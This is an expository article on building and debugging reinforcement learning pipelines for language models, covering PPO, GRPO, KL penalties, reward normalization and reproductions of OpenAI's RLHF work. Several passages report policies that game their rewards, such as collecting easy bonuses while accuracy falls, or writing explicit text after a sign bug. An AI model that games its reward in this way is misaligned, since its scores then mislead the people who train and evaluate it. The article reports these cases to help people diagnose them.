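# Building and debugging reinforcement learning pipelines for language models: a test for AI agents

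## How a language model is trained by reinforcement learning, and why errors stay hidden

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by scoring what it does rather than showing it what to do. Roughly, a language model writes several answers to a prompt, a grader scores them, and an optimizer changes the model's weights to make the higher-scoring answers more likely. Developers do this after pretraining the model on large amounts of text, and usually after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example responses. The score may come from a second network trained to predict human preferences, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or from an ordinary program that checks a mathematical answer or runs unit tests.

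A good deal of alignment research depends on reinforcement learning. For example, a researcher who wants to know whether a certain reward makes a model deceptive has to train a model on that reward and check its behavior. AI agents (language models that work in a loop with tools such as a shell, an editor and a GPU) could take over much of this research if they could build and repair the training pipelines. But these pipelines often break without an error message. In *Lecture 4* of a course on training language models, Lambert calls the hardest bugs "silent implementation mistakes" and gives wrong masking, stale caches and shape mismatches as examples.

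### One training step

RL treats the model under training as a policy, a rule that gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about runs on one or a few GPUs, walks through a single step. Slightly condensed, it goes like this:

1. The generator, an inference program such as vLLM or SGLang, takes a batch of prompts and samples a group of responses to each. One such response, or one whole multi-step episode, is a rollout. The generator also records the probability it gave to every token it chose.
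2. A reward function gives each rollout a number.
3. The pipeline turns these numbers into advantages. An advantage is how much better a rollout scored than some baseline, and it sets the direction and size of the update.
4. The trainer, a separate program such as FSDP or Megatron that holds the gradients and the optimizer, runs the policy over the finished rollouts and recomputes the probability of every token.
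5. The trainer combines the advantages with the old and new probabilities into a loss, and takes a gradient step.
6. The pipeline copies the new weights to the generator, which then starts on the next batch.

Generation takes most of the time because it is the only stage that has to work token by token, so engineers run it in a specialized program and copy the updated weights to that program at the end. Verma warns against treating this copy as bookkeeping. If it fails, the generator keeps using old weights and the training becomes off-policy, meaning that the policy learns from text that a different version of itself produced. The loss function is based on the assumption that any such gap is small and has been measured, but nothing crashes when that assumption is false.

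### The clipped PPO objective

Some gap is there by design. Rollouts are expensive, so it is tempting to take several gradient steps on each batch, and after the first of them the policy is no longer the one that wrote the text. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced for robotics simulations and Atari games, handles this by maximizing

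$$L(\theta)=\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\,\hat A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big],\qquad \rho_t=\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,/\,\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the current weights, and $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gives token $a_t$ after the text $s_t$, which is the prompt plus everything written so far. The policy that produced the rollouts is $\pi_{\text{old}}$. The importance ratio is $\rho_t$, the estimated advantage is $\hat A_t$, and $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$ is an average over the tokens in the batch. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ with the nearest endpoint. Schulman and colleagues suggest $\epsilon=0.2$.

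If a token has advantage +1 and its probability has already risen by 30%, the two terms are 1.3 and 1.2. The minimum is 1.2, a constant, so the gradient is zero and the probability gets no further push upward. If the probability has instead fallen by 30%, the terms are 0.7 and 0.8, the minimum is 0.7, and the gradient still pushes the probability back up. With a negative advantage, the two cases are reversed. Clipping therefore removes the incentive to move the probability too far in the desired direction, but still lets training correct a move in the wrong direction. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 without any limit on the update.

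The ratio should equal 1 on the first gradient step of every batch, because the old and new weights are still the same. If the trainer takes only one step per batch, the ratio should therefore always be 1 and clipping should have no effect. In real systems the ratio still drifts from 1, because the generator and trainer assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. This numerical mismatch can make a training run fail.

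### GRPO, with an example

PPO needs an advantage for every token, and usually gets it from a value model, a second network about as large as the policy that predicts how much reward is still to come. By Lambert's count, a PPO run on a 7-billion-parameter policy keeps four models in memory (the policy, the value model, a reward model and a frozen reference copy), which take up about 14 GB each, or 56 GB before any gradients.

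Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) drops the value model. It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek on training models for mathematics. The generator samples $G$ rollouts of the same prompt, these receive rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and rollout $i$ gets the advantage

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

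where mean and std are the average and the standard deviation of the group. Every token in the rollout receives the same $\hat A_i$.

Suppose a model tries a problem four times and only the first answer is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25. The squared distances from the mean are 0.5625 for the right answer and 0.0625 for each wrong one. Their average is 0.1875, and the square root of that, the standard deviation, is 0.433. The right answer gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about 1.73, and each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the right answer and pushes down those in each wrong answer a third as strongly.

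Two programs can still compute different advantages from the same rewards. Lambert's formula for the standard deviation divides by $G$, as in the example, but the code in the same lecture calls PyTorch's `.std()`, which divides by $G-1$ by default. That gives a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 0.433, and advantages of 1.5 and −0.5. The difference nearly vanishes with 64 rollouts per prompt, and it matters little compared with other choices about scaling and averaging in GRPO, but no test would catch it unless someone had decided beforehand which number was right.

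A group of answers with identical rewards gives the policy nothing to learn from. If all four answers are wrong, or all four are right, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero (or undefined, if the programmer forgot to add a small constant to the denominator). When the reward is always 0 or 1, the policy therefore learns only from prompts it sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, and there are fewer of these as it improves. Verma's first run stayed at a reward of 0.000 for 156 steps because the task was too hard for the model, so every answer received the same reward. The dashboard still showed activity throughout. Verma's remedy is to log the share of groups whose rewards are all the same, which distinguishes a run that has stopped learning from one that is learning slowly.

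### The reference model and the KL divergence

A policy that chases reward can wander off into text that scores well and is useless. The usual restraint is a reference model, a frozen copy of the policy, normally as it was after SFT. It differs from the "old" policy in the importance ratio, which is at most a few updates behind; the reference usually stays put for the whole run. The trainer measures how far the policy has moved from it by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

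$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}$$

where the sum runs over every token $a$ that could follow the text $s$. The divergence is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. It is also lopsided. If only two tokens are possible, and the policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1 where the reference gives 0.5 each, the divergence is about 0.37; with the models exchanged it is 0.51. In practice the trainer estimates it from the tokens the policy happened to sample, and there is more than one way to do that.

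PPO for language models traditionally subtracts the penalty from the reward, token by token. GRPO puts it in the objective, which in full is

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i}\frac1{T_i}\sum_{t}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\hat A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)\right]$$

where the sums run over the $G$ rollouts of a group and the $T_i$ tokens of rollout $i$, with $\rho_{i,t}$ the importance ratio of token number $t$ in that rollout, $\beta$ the weight of the penalty, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over prompts and their sampled groups. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 rollouts per question, $\beta=0.04$ and a single update per batch, and its 7-billion-parameter model went from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Many later runs that train models to reason leave the penalty out altogether,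 as Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes.

### Why faults stay silent

In supervised training, the data are fixed and the loss measures how well the model fits them, so a serious bug tends to show up as a loss that does not fall. RL has no equivalent measure. With one update per batch, every ratio is 1, so the first part of the GRPO objective is the average of the advantages in a group, which is zero by construction, even if a bug has shuffled the rewards at random. The shuffling changes the gradient, but the logged loss is only the KL penalty, which rises as the policy moves, whether the policy is getting better or worse.

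The policy also generates its own training data. A fault at one step changes the weights, which change the next batch of rollouts. An engineer may not notice until a hundred steps later, when the model repeats itself or stops after four tokens. There is no clean dataset for comparison.

Lambert's list of common silent bugs shows how small the causes can be: the loss includes the prompt's tokens, which the policy did not choose; the reward is assigned to the last position of a padded row instead of the last token written; the code uses stale probabilities as the current ones, so the ratio stays near 1 and clipping never takes effect. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a pilot run whose reward had several terms, one of which needed an instruction field that never arrived. That term scored zero every time without raising an error, so the run became a different experiment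 from the one its designers intended. Their trainer now will not start without the field. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) recounts an error in TRL, Hugging Face's RL library, where one line of the GRPO code replaced each token's importance ratio with an average over the sequence while correcting the KL term. The loss fell as usual, but the gradients were wrong throughout the affected runs. A contributor found the mistake by comparing the code with DeepSeek's specification; the training curves had not revealed it.

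A broken pipeline often produces a worse model, but not by enough to notice. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty reward checkers. In one of them, the experimenters inverted the rewards on 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still climbed from 4.82% to 72.02% on the test set MATH-500, compared with 75.85% with correct rewards. If a checker accepts wrong answers at rate $\rho^+$ and rejects right ones at rate $\rho^-$, and the errors are otherwise random, the learning signal is multiplied by $1-\rho^+-\rho^-$. When both rates are 40%, this factor is 0.2, so the signal is weaker but still points in the right direction, and the model can still improve. Anyone who saw only the faulty run would consider it a large success. However, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the experimenters inverted the rewards on 30% of the questions.

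Rewards that carry no information can also raise benchmark scores. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), random rewards noticeably raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, but did little for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct or harmed it. The paper's proposed explanation is that the Qwen model had seen the test problems in pretraining. On fresh problems, only correct rewards gave steady gains. Researchers still dispute why random rewards can help, but a rising score for a popular model on a popular benchmark is weak evidence that the reward code works.

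The training reward itself is worse evidence. Verma trained a search agent on a reward that combined a main score for correctness with small bonuses for behaviors such as citing evidence. The reward stayed at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%, because the policy had learned to collect the bonuses, which were easier to get than correct answers. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cover, leaky unit tests added 8.37 points to the training reward but only 0.20 to accuracy on held-out problems.

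Suppose now that an engineer suspects a fault, changes a line and runs the pipeline again. The score goes up by two points. Two runs of identical code also differ, since the random seed decides which rollouts the policy samples, and Verma works out how many seeds it takes to tell the difference:

$$n\approx\frac{(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2\cdot 2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of runs for each version of the code, $\Delta$ is the true gain, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds. The values $z_\alpha=1.96$ and $z_\beta=0.84$ correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. In Verma's runs $\sigma$ was about 5 points. Detecting a 5-point gain therefore takes 16 runs per version, and detecting a 2-point gain takes nearly 100.

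That $\sigma$ is probably high for well-resourced work. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) reports three GRPO runs with averages of 50.22, 50.16 and 49.50 over six mathematics benchmarks, a standard deviation of roughly 0.4. With that value in the formula, a single run per version would be enough to detect a 2-point gain, although three runs are too few to estimate the spread reliably. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition and one of the six benchmarks, the same runs differed by more than two points. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), in which AI agents trained a small model, found standard deviations mostly between one and three points across training seeds, but 5.6 on mathematics for one agent and 6.9 on code for another. Some of the noise comes from the evaluation rather than the training. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so one lucky answer adds about three points, and *A Sober Look at Progress in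 Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that scores on it moved by up to 15% when only the evaluation seed changed.

Each of these runs takes GPU time, often hours. Engineers can't confidently stop a run early, because in Verma's experience the curves trail the model's real ability by 50 to 100 steps, so a run that has been flat for ten steps may be fine. Verma says large published runs use dozens of GPUs for two weeks. Because runs take so much compute, people try a fix once, on one seed, and judge the result by how the curve looks.

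When code has unit tests, an agent can check it in seconds, and a failing test usually points near the fault. An RL pipeline takes hours to produce a noisy training curve, which can rise even when the code is wrong or stay flat even when it is right. The agent therefore has to work out for itself what evidence would show whether the code is correct.

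## Reproducing OpenAI's early RLHF results

OpenAI established the standard approach to RLHF in two papers. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarize text. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) focused on summarizing Reddit posts, a task known as TL;DR. Labelers preferred the summaries of its 1.3-billion-parameter model to the posters' own 61% of the time. Both papers used PPO with a KL penalty to optimize the language model against a reward model trained on labelers' comparisons.

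Other groups found these results hard to reproduce, partly because the papers mention many steps briefly or not at all. Shengyi Huang, a researcher at Hugging Face, studied OpenAI's code to recover these steps. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), which Huang wrote with Tianlin Liu and Leandro von Werra, rebuilds the 2019 pipeline. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), by Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, does the same for the TL;DR pipeline and lists 25 implementation details.

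### Recovering the recipe

OpenAI wrote the 2019 code in TensorFlow 1.x, and Huang's group could run it only on a rented Amazon server with eight 32 GB V100 GPUs, at about $31 an hour. Parts of the original datasets were corrupted or lost, so the group used similar datasets.

Once the old code ran, the group had correct numbers to compare with, which people who build a new RL pipeline lack. They saved the queries, responses and rewards from OpenAI's program, along with its metrics for the first two epochs of training, and checked their own PyTorch version against them. On the style tasks, the two programs produced nearly identical learning curves. The group did not reproduce the 2019 summarization results. One run took almost four days and cost about $3,000. The reward rose, but the policy overfitted and, unlike OpenAI's, did not learn to copy whole sentences.

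The papers left some steps ambiguous. Stiennon and colleagues write that the last layer of the reward model starts with random weights drawn from $\mathcal{N}(0,\,1/(d+1))$, where $d$ is the width of the model. The code has $1/\sqrt{d+1}$, so Huang and colleagues call the paper's number a typo, but the two agree if the paper's number is a variance and the code's is a standard deviation. Someone who took the paper's number for a standard deviation would start a model of width 2,048 with last-layer weights 45 times too small, and would see no error message.

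### The scale and offset of the reward

A reward model learns from pairs of answers, by minimizing

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the answer the labeler chose, $y_r$ the one the labeler rejected, and $\sigma$ the function $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 5 to every score leaves the loss unchanged. The zero point is therefore an accident of training. When Huang and colleagues trained 2.8-billion-parameter reward models with four different seeds, the average score on validation data was 0.925, with a standard deviation of 2.386 between seeds.

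Ziegler and colleagues sampled answers from the initial model and normalized their scores to have mean 0 and variance 1. The code multiplies every score by a gain of $1/s$ and adds a bias of $-\mu/s$, where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the raw scores. Huang's 6.9-billion-parameter reward models had an average $\mu$ of 4.783 and $s$ of 1.912 on validation data. With those values, the gain is 0.523 and the bias is −2.50, so a raw score of 6.695 becomes 1. Stiennon and colleagues only shifted the scores, so that the human-written summaries had an average score of 0.

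The scale matters because the policy maximizes the score minus a KL penalty with weight $\beta$. Suppose an engineer takes $\beta=0.10$ from a paper that normalizes its rewards, but forgets to normalize the reward model above. The objective is then

$$r_{\text{raw}}-0.10\,\text{KL}\;=\;1.912\,\big(r_{\text{norm}}-0.052\,\text{KL}\big)+4.783$$

PPO rescales the advantages, so the factor of 1.912 has little effect, and the penalty ends up about half as strong as the engineer intended. Stiennon and colleagues trained three 1.3-billion-parameter policies against the same reward model, and their results suggest how much this could matter. The final KL divergence from the SFT model was 3.8 at $\beta=0.10$, 9.4 at 0.07, and 19.0 at 0.05.

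Adding the same offset to every score should not change which answers are best. But OpenAI's 2019 code gives a fixed −1 to any answer that does not end properly, so an offset in the reward model's scores can change the ranking. Suppose that finished summaries score between −0.5 and 0.5. An offset of −3 lowers these scores to between −3.5 and −2.5, so an unfinished summary at −1 scores higher than all of them and the policy learns not to finish. Shifting the scores so that human-written summaries average 0 may not prevent this. In two of Huang and colleagues' examples, finished summaries by the 1-billion-parameter SFT model score −3.4 and −4.0.

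Failing to normalize reward scores can still destabilize PPO training. *Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization* (2025) describes runs in which the policy soon learned to write empty lines and random characters, which the reward model scored highly, while the KL divergence spiked. Normalizing the scores to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 stabilized training. Learning was then slow, which the paper attributes to PPO's conservative updates, although a relatively stronger KL penalty could also have contributed.

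### The KL penalty inside the reward

For each token the policy sampled, OpenAI's pipelines take its log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model, multiply the difference by $\beta$, and subtract the result from that token's reward. They add the reward model's score only at the last token.

The Hugging Face post uses an example with the prompt "usually" and the response ", he would", which is three tokens long. The reference model gives these tokens log-probabilities of −3.3213, −4.9980 and −3.8690. After one update the policy gives them −3.6528, −5.0406 and −3.2339, so the differences are −0.3315, −0.0426 and 0.6351. With $\beta=0.15$ and a score of 0.4, the rewards are 0.050, 0.006 and 0.305. The first two tokens get a small bonus because the policy now assigns them lower probabilities than the reference model does. The penalty over the whole response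 is 0.039.

The post prints these terms with a plus sign, whereas Ziegler and colleagues' formula has a minus. The mistake is presumably only in the text, since the post's learning curves match OpenAI's. But anyone who copied the example would get a pipeline that runs but rewards the policy for drifting away instead of penalizing it.

Ziegler and colleagues report a similar incident at OpenAI, where a refactoring flipped the sign of the reward during a run meant to make text more positive. Normally this would have produced gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, and by their account the policy still stayed close to natural language. Labelers had been told to give sexually explicit text the lowest ratings, so the policy learned to write it fluently. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished.

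A fixed $\beta$ has another drawback. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ but different seeds could end at quite different distances from the reference model, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore chose a target for the KL divergence and adjusted $\beta$ after every batch:

$$e=\operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{\text{KL}-\text{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\text{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right),\qquad \beta\leftarrow\beta\,(1+0.1\,e)$$

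If the target is 6 and the measured divergence is 9, the relative error is 0.5. The clip function cuts this to 0.2, so $\beta$ rises by 2%. Doubling $\beta$ takes at least 35 batches. That is a small part of a run of 2 million episodes, which has about 1,950 batches of 1,024, but it is too slow to stop a sudden collapse. For summarization, OpenAI used a fixed $\beta$ in both papers.

### Whitening rewards and advantages

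The 2019 code also whitens advantages and rewards within each minibatch. For advantages, it subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. For rewards, it does the same and then adds the mean back.

As in GRPO, the variance can be computed by dividing by $n$ or by $n-1$. TensorFlow defaults to $n$ and PyTorch to $n-1$. The Hugging Face post whitens nine rewards from 1.2 to 2.0 both ways, and the smallest becomes 0.05 with TensorFlow's variance and 0.14 with PyTorch's. The difference matters mainly to someone trying to match two programs' outputs digit for digit.

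Huang and colleagues made reward whitening optional and ran TL;DR with and without it. With whitening, the policies wrote shorter summaries and won fewer comparisons, but among summaries of similar length, the two versions did about equally well. Whitening may shorten summaries because, when scores are positive, it can add a small penalty for every extra token. For example, if a 30-token summary has a reward of 3 on its last token and 0 on the others, the mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.54. After whitening, the last token has a reward of about 5.5 and each of the others has about −0.09.

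### Where the answer ends

A TL;DR reward model is trained only on its score at the end-of-text (EOS) token. It also outputs a number at every other token, but training doesn't make those numbers meaningful. In one summary from Huang and colleagues, the score is 0.65 at the EOS token, 0.24 at the question mark just before it, and between −1.8 and −7.0 at the earlier tokens shown. Code that takes the score from the wrong position therefore trains the policy on numbers that look like ordinary rewards.

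The pipeline needs a rule for where each answer ends and what to do if it does not end. For the style tasks, the 2019 code always sampled 24 tokens, even if an end-of-text token appeared earlier. It then cut the text at the first period from token 16 onward, and gave a fixed reward of −1 if there was none. For TL;DR, Huang and colleagues sampled 53 tokens, cut each summary at its end-of-text token, and gave −1 to any summary without one. They call this the "EOS trick". It is partly a reconstruction, because they suspected but could not confirm that OpenAI had used the same rule in 2020. The trick gives every summary a defined reward and encourages the policy to finish within the limit.

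Padding can undo this. Sequences in a batch must have equal length, so the pipeline fills the short ones with padding tokens. GPT-2 has no padding token, so programmers commonly reuse the end-of-text token. The trainer leaves padding out of the SFT loss, so it also leaves out the real end-of-text tokens, and the model never learns to stop. Sharing the token can also break reward extraction, because Huang's code finds the end of a summary by taking the token before the first padding token. In the example above, it would stop at the question mark and return 0.24 instead of 0.65. Huang and colleagues added a separate padding token, and their trained policies learned to end their summaries.

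When a Reddit post exceeded the 512-token limit, OpenAI's code removed the last paragraph rather than cutting the post off mid-sentence. This shortened one post from 519 tokens to 449.

### Recomputing the same probabilities

Several ordinary settings can keep the importance ratio from starting at 1 on each batch, as it should.

One detail is how token positions are numbered. A transformer takes in each token's position as well as its identity, and padding should not use up positions. For a prompt of one real token and two padding tokens, followed by a three-token response, OpenAI's code assigns the positions 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3. To match this in Hugging Face's transformers library, the trainer has to pass the corrected positions when it recomputes probabilities, but not during generation, where the library already corrects them. According to a comment in the post's code, generation collapsed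 when both corrections were on.

Temperature can cause a similar discrepancy. A language model outputs a score called a logit for every possible token, and samplers often divide the logits by a temperature such as 0.7 to favor likely tokens. If only two tokens are possible, with logits of 2 and 0, dividing by 0.7 raises the first token's probability from 0.88 to 0.95. The trainer has to divide by the same temperature, or it will update a different distribution from the one that produced the samples. In an informal test without the division, Huang's group saw the KL divergence rise faster than expected and performance get worse.

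Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, so the same weights give different probabilities on each pass. The ratios therefore don't start at 1, and the KL estimate becomes noisier. OpenAI's 2019 code and the reproductions turn dropout off.

### Two versions of Adam

The strangest discrepancy was in the optimizer. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient, $m_t$, and of its square, $v_t$. At step $t$ it changes the weight by

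$$-\alpha\,\frac{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}{1-\beta_1^t}\cdot\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon_t}$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are the decay rates of the averages (unrelated to the KL weight). The small number $\epsilon_t$ keeps the denominator away from zero. In TensorFlow it is a constant $\epsilon$. In PyTorch it is $\epsilon\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}$, and with the usual $\beta_2=0.999$ this is 32 times smaller than $\epsilon$ at the first step and still about 3 times smaller at the hundredth. Weights with very small gradients therefore move further early in a PyTorch run, although the two programs have the same settings.

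Huang's group wrote a version of Adam for PyTorch that follows TensorFlow's formula, and compared all three after two epochs on the same data:

| Metric | OpenAI's code (TensorFlow) | PyTorch's Adam | TensorFlow-style Adam in PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate KL divergence | 0.00037 | 0.00237 | 0.00037 |
| Share of ratios clipped | 0.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Largest importance ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
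| Smallest importance ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |

The choice of optimizer made little difference to performance with the smallest GPT-2 model, but with GPT-2 XL, PyTorch's Adam produced spikes in the KL divergence, up to 17.5 in one seed. Still, the optimizer seems to matter more for matching OpenAI's curves than for getting a good model. The 2024 list of 25 details doesn't include the choice of optimizer.

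### Results on TL;DR

For the second reproduction, Huang and colleagues trained Pythia models (an open family of language models) with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using four seeds for each size. They used the same learning rate throughout, whereas OpenAI had searched for separate ones. Each PPO run lasted a million episodes with $\beta=0.05$.

Larger models did better at every stage. The reward models, from smallest to largest, agreed with labelers on 62.8%, 66.9% and 68.9% of validation pairs. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, chose the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy's summaries over the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. The two larger sizes also beat the 1.3-billion-parameter checkpoint that OpenAI had released. These win rates are not directly comparable with the 61% from 2020, which came from human labelers. GPT-3.5 also chose PPO summaries more often when they were longer,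 but they still beat SFT summaries of the same length.

Two of the four runs with the smallest model failed. Their KL divergences reached about 50 and 85, and GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time. One of these policies ran its words together without spaces. PPO itself had worked, because both runs ended with a higher total reward than the others, even after the KL penalty. At $\beta=0.05$, the penalty for a divergence of 85 is 4.25 points, so the reward model's score must have risen by more than that. The reward model was probably at fault, since the 1-billion-parameter reward models agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of pairs, compared with 73% and 77% for the larger ones. Choosing the best run by total reward alone would have selected one of the failures.

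### PPO-max

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) started from a plain PPO implementation with a 7-billion-parameter chat model and tested which of the known tricks kept it stable. They did not try to match an existing program.

Plain PPO collapsed even though the usual training curves looked healthy. The loss converged and the reward rose, but human and GPT-4 evaluations showed no matching improvement. The policy had found fixed patterns that earned high scores. The collapse was visible in other metrics. Responses grew longer, the KL divergence from the reference model climbed, and perplexity fell, meaning that the policy assigned very high probability to each token it generated.

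Dividing rewards by their standard deviation did not prevent the collapse. Also subtracting the mean and clipping the result to a narrow range kept training stable for a while. Wider ranges led to higher rewards later in training, but not to answers that people judged better. Clipping the advantages had a similar effect but was harder to tune. Zheng and colleagues advise against combining reward and advantage clipping with clipping of the value model's loss. Changing PPO's clipping threshold had little effect.

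Long runs stayed stable only with a penalty or bonus applied to the policy itself. An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied, could work, but changing one of its settings by 10% was enough to make training fail. A per-token KL penalty with a weight of 0.05 was more reliable. Anthropic had earlier used a weight of 0.001 and reported no significant effect. The two findings may not conflict, because the effect of a KL weight depends on the scale of the rewards.

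The reproductions and these ablations differ on how much the value model's initialization matters. Huang and colleagues follow OpenAI in starting it from the reward model, and say that this can greatly improve the early updates. Zheng and colleagues found that starting it from the SFT model led to similar results, but that training it for a while before PPO began helped.

PPO-max is the combination of techniques that worked best. It normalizes and clips rewards using running statistics, adds the KL penalty, trains the value model in advance, clips gradients and the value loss, and mixes in pretraining loss so that the model does not lose general ability. Training stayed stable for 10,000 steps. On English prompts designed to test harmlessness, human judges preferred the PPO-max model in 62% of cases and the SFT model in 5%. On helpfulness, the split was 44% to 30%. The ablations are better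 evidence about what prevents collapse than about what produces the best model, because they cover one model size and a subset of the training data, and many of the runs stopped before reaching their best result.

### What remains in 2025–2026 practice

PPO with a learned reward model is no longer the standard design. Hugging Face's March 2026 announcement, *TRL v1.0*, notes that rewards in mathematics, code and tool use now often come from verifiers or fixed checks. When a unit test that returns 0 or 1 replaces the reward model, the score has no arbitrary offset and doesn't need to be normalized to remove one. Methods such as GRPO also have no value model to initialize or train in advance.

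In 2019, OpenAI put the KL penalty inside the reward, and Hugging Face's *RLOO Trainer* still does. GRPO, which like RLOO compares several answers to the same prompt, puts it in the loss. Many recent runs omit the KL penalty.

TRL still includes PPO, and the sample command in Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* documentation uses a Pythia model and the learning rate from the TL;DR reproduction. The documentation also recommends the EOS trick, but the trainer subtracts a fixed penalty from an unfinished answer's score instead of replacing the score. This prevents an offset in the reward model from turning the penalty into a bonus. However, the score still comes from a position where the reward model's output has no defined meaning.

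Temperature still needs attention now that a separate program generates the text. In *Degraded RL training with v0.10.2*, a thread on the forum for the inference program vLLM, a developer describes patching an older version to report log-probabilities after temperature scaling. The new version seemed to make the patch unnecessary, but after the upgrade the developer's reward curves got worse, and the developer suspected changes to the sampler.

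## GRPO: how rewards are scaled, losses averaged and the KL penalty estimated

GRPO avoids many of the details that made OpenAI's results hard to reproduce, but it has others of its own. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports that an initial run of plain GRPO on the base model Qwen2.5-32B scored 30% on AIME 2024, where DeepSeek had reported 47%. The team suspected that DeepSeek's paper had left out critical details.

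Part of the difficulty is that "GRPO" refers to several algorithms. Implementations differ in whether they divide advantages by the group's standard deviation, how they average the loss over tokens, and how they estimate the KL penalty, if they have one. Each choice takes only a line or two of code.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

If rewards are 0 or 1 and a share $p$ of the group is correct, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. It is largest when half the answers are right and shrinks as the group becomes one-sided. With eight rollouts, the advantages of right and wrong answers are:

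| Right answers | Standard deviation | With the division (right / wrong) | Without it (right / wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.33 | 2.65 / −0.38 | 0.875 / −0.125 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.50 | 1.00 / −1.00 | 0.500 / −0.500 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.33 | 0.38 / −2.65 | 0.125 / −0.875 |

The division doubles the advantages in the evenly split group and triples them in the other two, so very hard and very easy prompts gain weight relative to the rest. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls this a difficulty bias. The evenly split group still has more influence after the division, because its absolute advantages add up to 8.0, compared with 5.3 in a one-sided group. Without the division, the sums are 4.0 and 1.75. Verma therefore overstates the effect in describing the nearly decided prompts as drowning out the contested ones.

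*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), drawing on earlier work, treats the division as a change of objective. With very large groups and no clipping, an algorithm without the division maximizes each prompt's success rate $p$, while GRPO maximizes $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. Under GRPO's objective, raising a success rate from 1% to 2% counts about four times as much as raising it from 50% to 51%, and so does raising it from 98% to 99%. A researcher might well want extra weight on hard prompts, but it is harder to see why anyone would want it on prompts the model already solves almost every time.

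Liu and colleagues' alternative, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), subtracts the group's mean from each reward without further scaling. This is almost the same as RLOO, which compares each answer with the average of the others. For rewards of 1, 0, 0, 0, Dr. GRPO gives advantages of 0.75 and −0.25, and RLOO gives 1 and −0.33. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that, for a group of $G$ answers, RLOO's advantages are $G/(G-1)$ times Dr. GRPO's. This factor is the same for every prompt, so it acts like a slightly different learning rate.

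Removing the division by the standard deviation also makes the advantages smaller. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that they shrink by nearly a factor of 3 for groups of 8 and by up to a factor of 10 for groups of 64 to 128. A KL term in the loss doesn't shrink with them, so the same $\beta$ then holds the policy closer to the reference model.

### Dividing by the length of the response

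GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each response and then over the responses, so every response counts equally, however long it is. DAPO averages over all tokens in the group instead. Dr. GRPO divides the summed token losses by a constant, such as the maximum length.

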